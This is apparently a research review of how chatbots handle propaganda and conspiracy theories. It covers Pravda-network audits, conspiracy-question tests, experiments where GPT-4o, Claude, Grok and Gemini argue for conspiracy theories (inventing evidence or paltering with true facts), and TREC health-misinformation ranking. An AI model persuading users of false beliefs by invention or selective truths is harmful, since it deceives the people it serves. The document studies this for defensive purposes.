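- **Prompts.** Three of the 13 prompts concerned claims that major outlets had widely debunked, which makes them easy. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and the other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, that would be 21 out of 160, or 13%. The easier prompts therefore can't explain the whole gap.
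- **Wording.** Prompts in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), the study's appendix, include plain questions such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" In an audit the year before, NewsGuard had put each narrative to the chatbots in three ways, one of which assumed that it was true. If it did so again, its prompts were harder.
- **Chatbots.** NewsGuard tested ten products and Alyukov and colleagues tested four. Products differ widely. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which covered false news claims in general, Euronews (2025) reports rates of 10% for Claude and 46% for Perplexity.
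- **Scoring.** Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim. They accuse NewsGuard of also counting answers that mentioned a claim and flagged it as disinformation, and of not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules.
- **Timing.** NewsGuard's report was itself a widely read debunking. By the time Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on April 22, 2025, a chatbot could have found coverage of the very claims in it. When a writer for UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, later tried two of the prompts, ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checks.

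Nobody outside NewsGuard can say how much each difference contributed without its full prompts and scoring. Chatbots probably repeated Pravda's claims rarely when users asked plainly about well-covered subjects, and more often when the questions were obscure or leading.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the 34 citations they found to data voids. All of them came from the NewsGuard prompts and the obscure ones, and none from the prompts about widely debunked claims. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have turned up across all types of prompt.

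I find the first half of this convincing and the second half less so. A flood of propaganda would be most visible where little else competes with it, so successful grooming could produce the same pattern. The researchers say they can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular gaps, but they doubt it here because the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Citations also show only what a chatbot found by searching. It could repeat a false claim it learned in training without citing a source.

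The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. In Lawfare, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi also describes propaganda sites exploiting data voids. The remaining disagreement is mostly about intent, which affects the remedy. Blocking known propaganda sites helps against a deliberate campaign, but more reporting is needed where reliable coverage is scarce.

### Newer audits

NewsGuard's wider audits test chatbots on false claims in the news, from any source. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had in the meantime given the chatbots web access and made them less likely to decline to answer. Both changes make chatbots more useful but remove a safeguard, because declining is reasonable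 when there is nothing reliable to find. Some of NewsGuard's reports count declining as a failure. For example, Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) tracks how often chatbots repeat a false claim "or decline to provide an answer".

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a more openly documented test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

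The table compares four audits. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the counts behind NPR's lower figure. The January 2026 row comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

| Audit | Test material | Chatbots | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda narratives | 10 | Repeated the claim | 33% |
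| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Pravda claims | 4 | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false news claims | 11 | Repeated the claim | over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 state-backed narratives | 6 | Did not challenge the claim at all | 7% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Same | 6 | Did not clearly debunk the claim | about 25% |

The two NPR rows describe the same 180 answers, so the scoring method alone can change a result by about 18 percentage points. By comparison, the gap between NewsGuard's first audit and the Harvard journal's study is 28 points. Many of the answers in between were muddled. For example, when asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

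The search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results, or 15%. NPR's test was lenient, since a page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. But one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links, though Google's failed much less often than Bing's.

The newer evidence also supports the data-void explanation. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of the false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may pick claims that are easier to refute, which would explain part of the gap.

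The language of the question also matters. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, again counting non-responses. Chatbots can also help users by finding sources in other languages. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in English.

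### Accurate news that a chatbot calls false

All the audits in the table start from false claims, and most claims in AVeriTeC are also false, so both provide little evidence of how often chatbots rebut accurate news.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, listed 39 major chatbot errors from five months, mostly about images and videos. In some of them, a chatbot rejected accurate information. Grok wrongly said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York and that the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated, and still did so after Full Fact had published an article about the footage. The list doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out the questions that the chatbots answered correctly.

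Such mistakes can change what people believe. In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), participants became less likely to believe true headlines that an AI fact-check wrongly labelled as false, and more likely to believe false headlines that the AI was unsure about. Today's models make fewer such errors than those of 2023, but people may trust them more.

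Tests with both true and false claims would measure this better. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes one in which 15 models had to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Built-in web search helped some models more than others.

### Questions about conspiracy theories

A user can also ask a chatbot for the case against an accurate account. FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025) tested this in November 2024 by posing as a "casually curious" person who has heard a theory and wants to know more. They wrote neutral and leading questions about nine theories. Five were old, including the theories that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and that aircraft spray harmful chemicals. The other four came from that year's news, such as the claim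 that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton.

The researchers put the questions to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity and Grok-2 Mini, and tested Grok in both its normal mode and its joking "Fun Mode". They then coded each answer for ten features, including whether it countered the theory with facts, pointed to verified sources, presented the theory and the evidence as comparable, or encouraged the user to look into the theory further.

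Most answers described the theory and countered it with facts, but the products differed:

- **Perplexity** was the most consistent at giving facts and pointing to verified sources.
- **Copilot** often gave facts but did not direct users to verified sources.
- **Gemini** avoided 36 of the questions with stock replies, especially on politics.
- **Grok** often created false balance, and Fun Mode did so most of all. Asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked and left the matter open.

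The chatbots countered the theory about as often when the question was leading (78% of answers) as when it was neutral (73%). The researchers asked each question only once, though, and a persistent user might have got more answers that didn't counter the theory.

One of Grok's answers about September 11 resembles the demolition example at the start of this report. The answer included a claim that Grok had debunked the inside-job theory, followed by a list of places to explore it, including two websites that promote it. Warnings in the list noted that experts had disputed the material. Grok correctly rejected the theory but still retrieved texts supporting it because the user had asked for them. A warning beside a link is better than none, but the user may follow the link and forget the warning.

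Responses varied by subject as well as by chatbot. Every chatbot entertained alternative theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and some recommended books and documentaries that promote them. FitzGerald and colleagues see this as a gap in the safeguards, although they accept that genuine questions about the case remain. They suspect that companies add protections one topic at a time, which leaves new theories uncovered, and they recommend training chatbots to recognise conspiratorial lines of questioning on any subject. That would help with theories too new to have been debunked, but it could also lead a chatbot to dismiss a reasonable question about a real cover-up.

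All the products have changed since 2024, and doing well on old conspiracy theories doesn't mean a product will do well on breaking news. Perplexity performed best in this study, but nine months later it repeated false claims in 46% of its answers in NewsGuard's audit. The web has many careful rebuttals of the September 11 theories, but often none of a story published the same day.

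## Experiments in which AI argues for and against conspiracy theories

Since 2024, a group of psychologists has been measuring how far a chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, or into one. Their chatbots generate arguments rather than rank existing ones, so the experiments test how rebuttals affect people, not how a retrieval system finds them. ArguAna and the Touché debates could not test this effect because neither involved readers whose minds might change. The researchers call arguing against a conspiracy theory "debunking" and arguing for one "bunking".

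### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain what had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. Across two experiments with 2,190 believers, the conversations lowered belief by about 20% on average. In the first experiment, the effect had not faded two months later. These results challenged a common view in psychology that such beliefs satisfy emotional needs and therefore resist evidence.

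A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true and the other as misleading. But the model was instructed to argue against whatever theory the participant named. In 1.2% of cases that theory was true, as with MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The conversations did not measurably lower belief in these true conspiracies, which is reassuring, but only about two dozen people named one.

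*Science*, which published the paper, later attached a formal notice of concern to it. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the paper and its published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that problems with the public dataset made some figures hard to reproduce. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers say the findings still hold after a reanalysis. Later experiments by the same group found the effect again in new participants, which is more reassuring than the reanalysis.

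### What makes debunking work

One of these follow-ups, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), examined why the conversations work by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people in total. Participants' belief started at an average of about 81 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
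| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
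| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the other features may still matter a little.

Without facts, the model still told people their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of September 11. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Because this version removed facts, sources and reasoning together, the experiment can't show which matters most.

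Who people think they are talking to seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people in which debunking worked about as well when participants thought their partner was a human expert as when they thought it was an AI.

A single message kept an estimated 79% of the standard conversation's effect. This result is the most relevant to retrieval, since a retrieval system usually returns a text and does not hold a conversation. However, the model wrote that message for one person, and general information seems to have much less effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Compared with a chat about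 something else, conversations about the conspiracy theories lowered belief by about 7 points more, while a fixed list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1 point more.

Tailoring was not the only difference between the conversations and the list, but the comparison suggests that a rebuttal should address the reader's own reasons. Counter-argument retrieval is designed to find such rebuttals. It favors texts that address the same aspects of an argument, which may make its results more persuasive, including when they are conspiratorial rebuttals of accurate claims.

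The effect was also smaller than in the 2024 experiments, probably because so little was known. After the Trump shooting, the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking questions, which is sensible when little reliable information is available.

### Talking people into one

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 US adults. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

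Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. For bunking, it was instructed to make the most compelling case possible, argue like a confident expert and invent evidence if necessary. Bunking raised belief by 13.7 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the chatbot cited supposed classified documents and laboratory tests.

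Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It argued for conspiracy theories just as readily, and the results were similar. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points, and debunking lowered it by 12.9.

Across all four studies, the AI changed people's beliefs most on the theory that September 11 was an inside job. The average effects of arguing for it and against it were 38.7 points apart, compared with 18.3 for theories about Area 51, a secret US air base. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

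The researchers chose participants who were uncertain so that they could compare bunking and debunking in similar people. The results therefore can't show whether a chatbot could make a firm sceptic believe a conspiracy theory. They are more relevant to undecided readers who want to hear the case against NIST's account.

Some of the theories may also be true. A common one was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which has received serious attention since 2021. Raising belief in such a theory does not necessarily mislead anyone.

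### How participants rated the chatbots

In Study 1, participants rated the arguments of the bunking chatbot, which argued for a conspiracy theory, as stronger than those of the debunking chatbot (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also said the bunking chatbot gave them more new information and seemed more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The same pattern appeared in Study 2. The researchers suggest this happened because the bunking chatbot affirmed a theory the participant already found partly credible, while the debunking chatbot had to challenge it.

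However, the paper also reports a combined analysis of all four studies in which participants supposedly rated the debunking chatbot 0.23 standard deviations higher. This contradicts the paper's abstract and discussion, which both say people preferred the bunking chatbot.

The sentence reporting the combined result most likely swaps the two conditions. Studies 1 and 2 include almost half of the participants, and averaging their four rating differences gives the bunking chatbot a lead of about 0.25 standard deviations. To produce the combined result as reported, the other two studies would have to favour the debunking chatbot by roughly 0.7 standard deviations, a large change that the paper never discusses. With the conditions switched back, the combined figure of 0.23 fits the earlier results well.

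Until the researchers clarify this, the separate results from Studies 1 and 2 are safer to use. They suggest that user ratings would be a poor safeguard, because training a chatbot to earn high ratings could reward bunking.

### An instruction to use only accurate claims

Study 3 repeated Study 2, but instead of permitting GPT-4o to invent evidence, the researchers told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking then raised belief by only 4.55 points, while debunking still lowered it by 10.98.

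The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the conspiracy theory. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but with 64% of the effect it had in Study 2, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two gives

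0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3

which is close to the reported 4.55. The researchers attribute the improvement largely to the model's changing sides. By this calculation, weaker arguments account for slightly more of it, since they took the effect from 11.9 points to 7.6 and the changes of side removed about another 3.

The comparison between Study 2 and Study 3 is less reliable than the one between bunking and debunking within Study 3, because the researchers recruited the samples for the two studies separately. The average participant was 59 in Study 2 and 48 in Study 3. But age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, so the age gap probably doesn't explain a difference of more than 7 points. The researchers did not preregister Study 3 and call its results exploratory.

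The instruction is an easy safeguard to add and did not noticeably weaken debunking. Its main weakness is that the chatbot's operator decides whether to include it. It could help a company whose chatbot might mislead users by accident, but a propagandist would leave it out.

An accuracy instruction also conflicts with scoring like Touché's, which penalised a system for defending a round Earth. A developer who adds such an instruction to a debating system should therefore stop penalising the system for conceding.

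### Misleading people with true statements

The accuracy instruction did not stop bunking completely, partly because a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. This is called paltering. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for the case against NIST's account of the World Trade Center collapse, and it replies with three facts:

- Burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel.
- A third tower, which no plane had hit, also collapsed that day.
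- In 1962 US military leaders proposed staging attacks and blaming them on Cuba.

All three claims are true, and together they suggest that the government blew up the towers. The chatbot has left out that steel weakens well below its melting point, that NIST found that fire brought down the third tower too, and that the Kennedy administration rejected the 1962 plan.

Checking the claims one by one would miss the deception, because each claim would pass. The chatbot deceives by selecting facts that lead readers to a conclusion it never has to state. A fact-checker would have to ask what readers are likely to conclude and which missing facts would change that conclusion.

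Costello and colleagues found signs of paltering (misleading people with true statements) even when the chatbot was free to lie. In Study 1, 26.5% of the claims supporting the bunking chatbot's side scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 11.8% for the debunking chatbot, so most of the bunking claims were not clearly false. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

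A Perplexity AI tool that searches the web produced these accuracy scores. Earlier research found that its verdicts tend to match those of professional fact-checkers, but it may be less reliable on obscure claims because searches for them are more likely to return the conspiracy theorists' own pages. Some conversations that scored well may therefore have contained falsehoods.

### Why a corpus of true passages is not enough

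Retrieval can mislead people in the same way. Suppose a corpus contains 100 true passages about the collapse of the towers. Ninety-five describe the impact, the fires and the weakened steel, and five describe oddities like those in the chatbot's reply. If a user submits NIST's account and asks for counter-arguments, a good system will put the five oddities at the top, because only they seem to oppose NIST's account.

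The results page would then contain only true statements from reliable sources and still leave the reader with a false impression. Neither a list of approved publishers nor a faithfulness check would catch this, because the sources are reliable and a summary could follow them exactly.

The reader is also likely to overestimate what the five passages prove. Any large, complicated event leaves some odd facts behind, and a system that looks for opposing passages will find them whether the official account is right or wrong. Finding them is therefore very weak evidence against that account, but a reader who thinks the results are a fair sample won't realise this.

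A developer could reduce the problem by retrieving the best reply to each opposing passage and showing the two together, much as a second AI answers the first in a staged debate before a judge decides. The passage about jet fuel would then appear next to a fact-check about softened steel. Showing how many passages support and oppose the claim could also help, but probably less, because copied articles can easily inflate those counts, as the Pravda network's millions of pages suggest.

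### Differences between models

Study 4 compared four models that were among the most advanced at the time. All four had their normal safeguards, but the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
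|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the conspiracy theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%, so people believed the theory less afterward. This safeguard is stronger than the accuracy instruction in Study 3 because it held even when the operator explicitly allowed the model to lie. However, a model that refuses to argue for any conspiracy theory would also refuse to defend a true one.

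The other three models changed belief substantially in both directions. When told to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude raised belief at least as much as the other two, even though the share of its claims that were false was about half theirs. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the evidence that selected facts can mislead people very effectively.

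These results apply to the specific model versions tested. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, argued for conspiracy theories as readily with its safeguards as without them, so how one of a company's models behaves is a poor guide to how its next one will. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with version 3.1 during the study.

Whether a model complies also depends on how the user presents the material. In *CONSPIRED* (2025), Bates, Glockner and colleagues asked six models to rewrite 50 false claims and 50 excerpts from conspiracy articles in a more journalistic style. The claims came from the fact-checking collection AVeriTeC and covered topics similar to those in the excerpts. The models complied without resistance for 40.3% of the conspiratorial excerpts and 19.7% of the false claims. GPT-4o refused to rewrite just three of the 50 excerpts.

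The researchers think models have learned to recognise well-known false claims but not conspiratorial reasoning, such as treating all evidence against a theory as part of the plot. That is plausible, but the excerpts were also longer than the claims, and models may rewrite a paragraph more readily than a single false sentence.

Topic matters as well. In the 2024 tests with casually curious questions, FitzGerald reports, chatbots strongly opposed theories with a racist or antisemitic element.

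### Corrections and large changes of mind

A corrective conversation reversed the effects of bunking, at least immediately. After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, then had GPT-4o rebut the first chatbot's false claims in a second conversation. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its original level. In Study 4 participants in the debunking group also had a second conversation but kept their new beliefs, so the corrections did not simply undo whatever the first conversation had done.

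These corrections were nearly ideal because they came immediately and the correcting model could read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead. A reader who finds a conspiratorial essay through a search engine is unlikely to get such a correction. Rebutting false claims should also work less well against paltering, because there are fewer false claims to rebut.

The immediate corrections were ethically necessary, but they mean that nobody knows how long the effects of bunking would last. The two-month result from 2024 applies only to debunking.

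Debunking also produced very large changes of mind more often. In Study 1, 16% of participants in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 8% in the bunking group, and Study 4 found a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely.

Part of the gap may come from the scale. Participants started at about 55 on average, so more of them probably had room for a large fall in belief than for a large rise. A 40-point fall requires a starting belief of at least 40, while a 40-point rise requires one of at most 60.

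### What people would post

Debunking had its clearest advantage in what people said they would share. In Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to publish each one. The researchers counted a post as shared if its rating was above 50 out of 100.

After debunking, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post against it rose by 22.2. Bunking had much less effect. The proportion who would share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect on what people would share as bunking did.

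This difference appeared even though the two kinds of conversation changed private beliefs by similar amounts. The researchers think people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Debunking made people less willing to share conspiratorial posts even when it had not weakened their belief.

The posts were hypothetical, since it would have been unethical to encourage people to publish conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues cite research showing that answers about hypothetical posts are a reasonable guide to real behaviour. But participants knew that researchers would read their answers, and some may have wanted to seem responsible. The sample also left out committed believers, who probably write many of the conspiratorial posts that people see online.

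The researchers suggest that debunking could therefore have the advantage if bots on both sides competed online. That would require the debunking bots to reach as many people as the bunking bots, but a propagandist's bots could keep posting even if they convinced no one to share their posts.

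## Health search that ranks helpful pages above harmful ones

ArguAna has no extra penalty for ranking a harmful text first. The main attempt to add one was the Health Misinformation track, which ran from 2019 to 2022 at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Clarke, Maistro and Smucker explain in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* that the track treats incorrect information as harmful, not merely irrelevant, so systems must try to keep it out of the top results.

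### Questions with a known answer

The 2021 competition had 50 questions about whether a treatment works, half about helpful treatments and half about unhelpful ones. The organisers settled each answer beforehand from a source they considered credible. For "Should I apply ice to a burn?", the answer was no, based on a page from UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin.

Clarke, Maistro and colleagues give another example in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*: "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?" The answer was again no, and the source was the website of the company that makes the lubricant. A company has little reason to discourage people from using its product, so its "no" is believable, though a "yes" from the same page would have been poor evidence.

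The systems searched more than a billion English web pages from April 2019, a collection that nobody had screened the way contributors screen a debate website. NIST's assessors then read the pages that the systems had ranked highly. The instructions, published by TREC (2021), told them to imagine someone looking for the answer to a medical question and to judge three things about each page:

- **Usefulness:** whether the page contains material that would help this person answer the question.
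- **Supportiveness:** whether it supports the treatment, advises against it or does neither.
- **Credibility:** how far the assessor, using the track's guidelines, would trust it.

The organisers chose a single official answer, yes or no, for each question. The assessors did not consult it while judging pages. Afterwards, the organisers compared each page's advice with the official answer. They counted a page as correct if it encouraged a treatment that works, according to that answer, or discouraged one that doesn't.

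Judging a page by its overall advice can catch paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, which checking claims one at a time can miss. Suppose a page says that ice numbs pain, that it costs nothing and that people have put it on burns for generations. Each statement could be true, but an assessor would record that the page supports using ice, and the page would count as incorrect. However, a page that warns against ice for an invented reason would count as correct.

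### Which page is worst

In 2021 the organisers combined the judgments of usefulness, correctness and credibility into 16 levels of preference, from 12 down to −3. A very useful, correct page of excellent credibility gets 12. Among correct pages, credibility matters more than usefulness. A useless page gets 0, and every incorrect page ranks below it.

The lowest level, −3, is for incorrect pages with excellent credibility, presumably because readers are most likely to believe them. A list of approved publishers could let such pages through.

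The three negative levels grade harm only by a page's credibility, so wrong advice about a minor burn and wrong advice about a heart attack would get the same level if the two pages looked equally trustworthy.

### The compatibility measure

Clarke, Maistro and Smucker advise against scoring these levels with nDCG, the measure that BEIR and MTEB use for ArguAna. nDCG requires a value for how much a reader gains from each page, but the levels record only which pages are better than others. It also ignores incorrect information. They instead use compatibility, which *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) describes as the similarity of a system's ranking to an ideal ranking. If several pages are equally good, any order of them is ideal, and compatibility uses the ideal ranking closest to the system's own.

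The similarity score is rank-biased overlap (RBO). *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021), a paper on an unrelated subject that uses the same score, gives the formula. With S for the system's ranking and I for the ideal one, it is

RBO(S, I) = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · |S_d ∩ I_d| / d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

S_d and I_d are the top d pages of each ranking, and |S_d ∩ I_d| is the number of pages they share. The value p, between 0 and 1, is the chance that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next. A low p puts most of the weight on the first few results. The score ranges from 0 for rankings with nothing in common to 1 for identical rankings.

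The track computes compatibility twice for each question, once against an ideal ranking of the helpful pages and once against a ranking of the harmful pages, with the most harmful first. A good system scores high on the first and low on the second. In 2022 the main score was helpful compatibility minus harmful compatibility.

For an invented example, suppose that five pages turn up for the question about ice:

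- **H1**, from a hospital, advises against ice and has excellent credibility.
- **H2**, from a nurse's blog, also advises against ice and has good credibility.
- **X1**, an out-of-date first-aid manual, recommends ice and has excellent credibility.
- **X2**, an anonymous forum post, recommends ice and has low credibility.
- **N** is about ice sculpture.

The first four are equally useful by the track's definition. The ideal helpful ranking is H1, H2, and the harmful one is X1, X2. With p = 0.5 and the sum stopped at rank five, a system that returns H1, H2, X1, X2, N scores

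helpful = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 2/3 + 0.0625 × 2/4 + 0.03125 × 2/5 ≈ 0.877

harmful = 0.125 × 1/3 + 0.0625 × 2/4 + 0.03125 × 2/5 ≈ 0.085

The table compares it with two other rankings. The nDCG column counts only whether each page is useful.

| Ranking | nDCG | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, X1, X2, N | 1.00 | 0.877 | 0.085 | 0.792 |
| X1, X2, H1, H2, N | 1.00 | 0.085 | 0.877 | −0.792 |
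| H1, H2, N, X1, X2 | 0.96 | 0.877 | 0.028 | 0.849 |

The first two rankings both have perfect nDCG, although one starts with two pages of bad advice. The third has slightly lower nDCG because pages about ice sculpture displace pages about burns, but it has the best difference of the three because the bad advice is further down.

A system that returned only irrelevant pages would score 0 on both measures, and so 0 overall. In 2021, 19 of the 41 systems that used neither human help nor the official answer scored below 0.

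### Better relevance, more harm

One of the 19 was the organisers' baseline, an ordinary keyword search. It scored 0.122 for helpful pages and 0.144 for harmful ones, so its rankings were slightly closer to the worst possible results than to the best.

Improving relevance alone raised both scores. A University of Waterloo reranker with no information about the right answer raised the helpful score to 0.195 and the harmful one to 0.153. The pattern was clearer the following year. *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model* (Pradeep and Lin, 2024) reports that a similar reranker raised the helpful score from 0.193 to 0.284 and the harmful one from 0.149 to 0.194. Harmful pages can rise because they are often relevant to the query, as when someone asks about ice for burns and a page confidently recommends it. Pradeep and Lin also blame the training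 data, which consists mostly of credible pages and so gives rerankers few examples of bad pages to learn from.

Another Waterloo team searched only a part of the web that it had selected for credible health pages. Using the same kind of keyword search as the baseline, the team raised the helpful score to 0.164 and lowered the harmful score to 0.123. The improvement was modest, and plenty of wrong advice remained.

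Webis, a German team that included two of ArguAna's creators, tried reordering search results by how pages used argument. The best version scored 0.129 and 0.144, compared with 0.128 and 0.145 without the change. This was a weak test, because the team reordered only the top 20 results, and only for queries that seemed to call for arguments. But it gave no sign that well-argued health pages are more often right.

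### Vera

The most successful system of the track, Vera, came from Ronak Pradeep, Jimmy Lin and others at Waterloo. The original version did not work out whether a treatment was effective. As *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) points out, it takes the correct response as an input, along with the question. It then works like this:

1. **Keyword search.** A fast search returns 1,000 pages.
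2. **Rewording.** The question becomes a statement of the answer, such as "Ice does not help a burn."
3. **Relevance.** A reranker reads the statement with each page and produces a relevance score s, between 0 and 1. It splits long pages into overlapping passages and uses the best passage's score.
4. **Stance.** A second model, which is Vera proper, reads the question and the page. It estimates the probability t that the page presents the treatment as effective and the probability f that the page presents it as ineffective.
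5. **Combination.** The system adds the relevance and stance scores together and sorts the pages by the total.

The final score is

score = λ · s + (1 − λ) · (t − f) if the answer is yes
score = λ · s + (1 − λ) · (f − t) if the answer is no

The weight λ sets how much relevance counts. When λ is 0.95, the remaining 5% is enough to decide the order of pages that are about equally relevant. Suppose the first-aid manual has s = 0.97, t = 0.90 and f = 0.05, and the hospital page has s = 0.93, t = 0.05 and f = 0.90. With the answer "no", the manual scores 0.879 and the hospital page 0.926, so the hospital page ranks first despite its lower relevance. With the answer "yes", the manual ranks first, scoring 0.964 against 0.841 for the hospital page.

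The stance model learned from the assessors' judgments in the 2019 competition, and its final training took about 40 minutes on one of Google's AI processors. The team called it LabelT5 in the 2020 competition, which dealt with COVID-19. Pradeep, Ma and colleagues report in *H2oloo at TREC 2020* that averaging its scores with the relevance model's lowered the harmful score to 0.016, from 0.120 for keyword search, and raised the helpful score to 0.490, from 0.368. *Vera* (2021), the paper on the system, reports that the team's best entry beat the runner-up by 19.2 points, a relative improvement of 68%.

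The same team also tried a simple credibility signal, adding the words "Clinical Studies, FDA, CDC, Health Officials, WHO or researchers say" to the start of each reworded question. They hoped to attract pages that cite such authorities, though any page can name an authority and misquote it. The harmful score fell from 0.075 to 0.065, but the helpful score fell further, from 0.511 to 0.483.

In 2021 Vera scored 0.297 for helpful pages and 0.038 for harmful ones. People who knew the official answer and spent a limited time searching for correct pages scored 0.264 and 0.055. The comparison slightly favours Vera, because the scoring rewards putting the most credible pages first, which the searchers did not try to do.

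### Predicting the answer

A real search engine is not given the correct answers to health questions. In 2022 the organisers withheld the answers until after the evaluation and added a separate contest to predict them, so the Waterloo team built two predictors.

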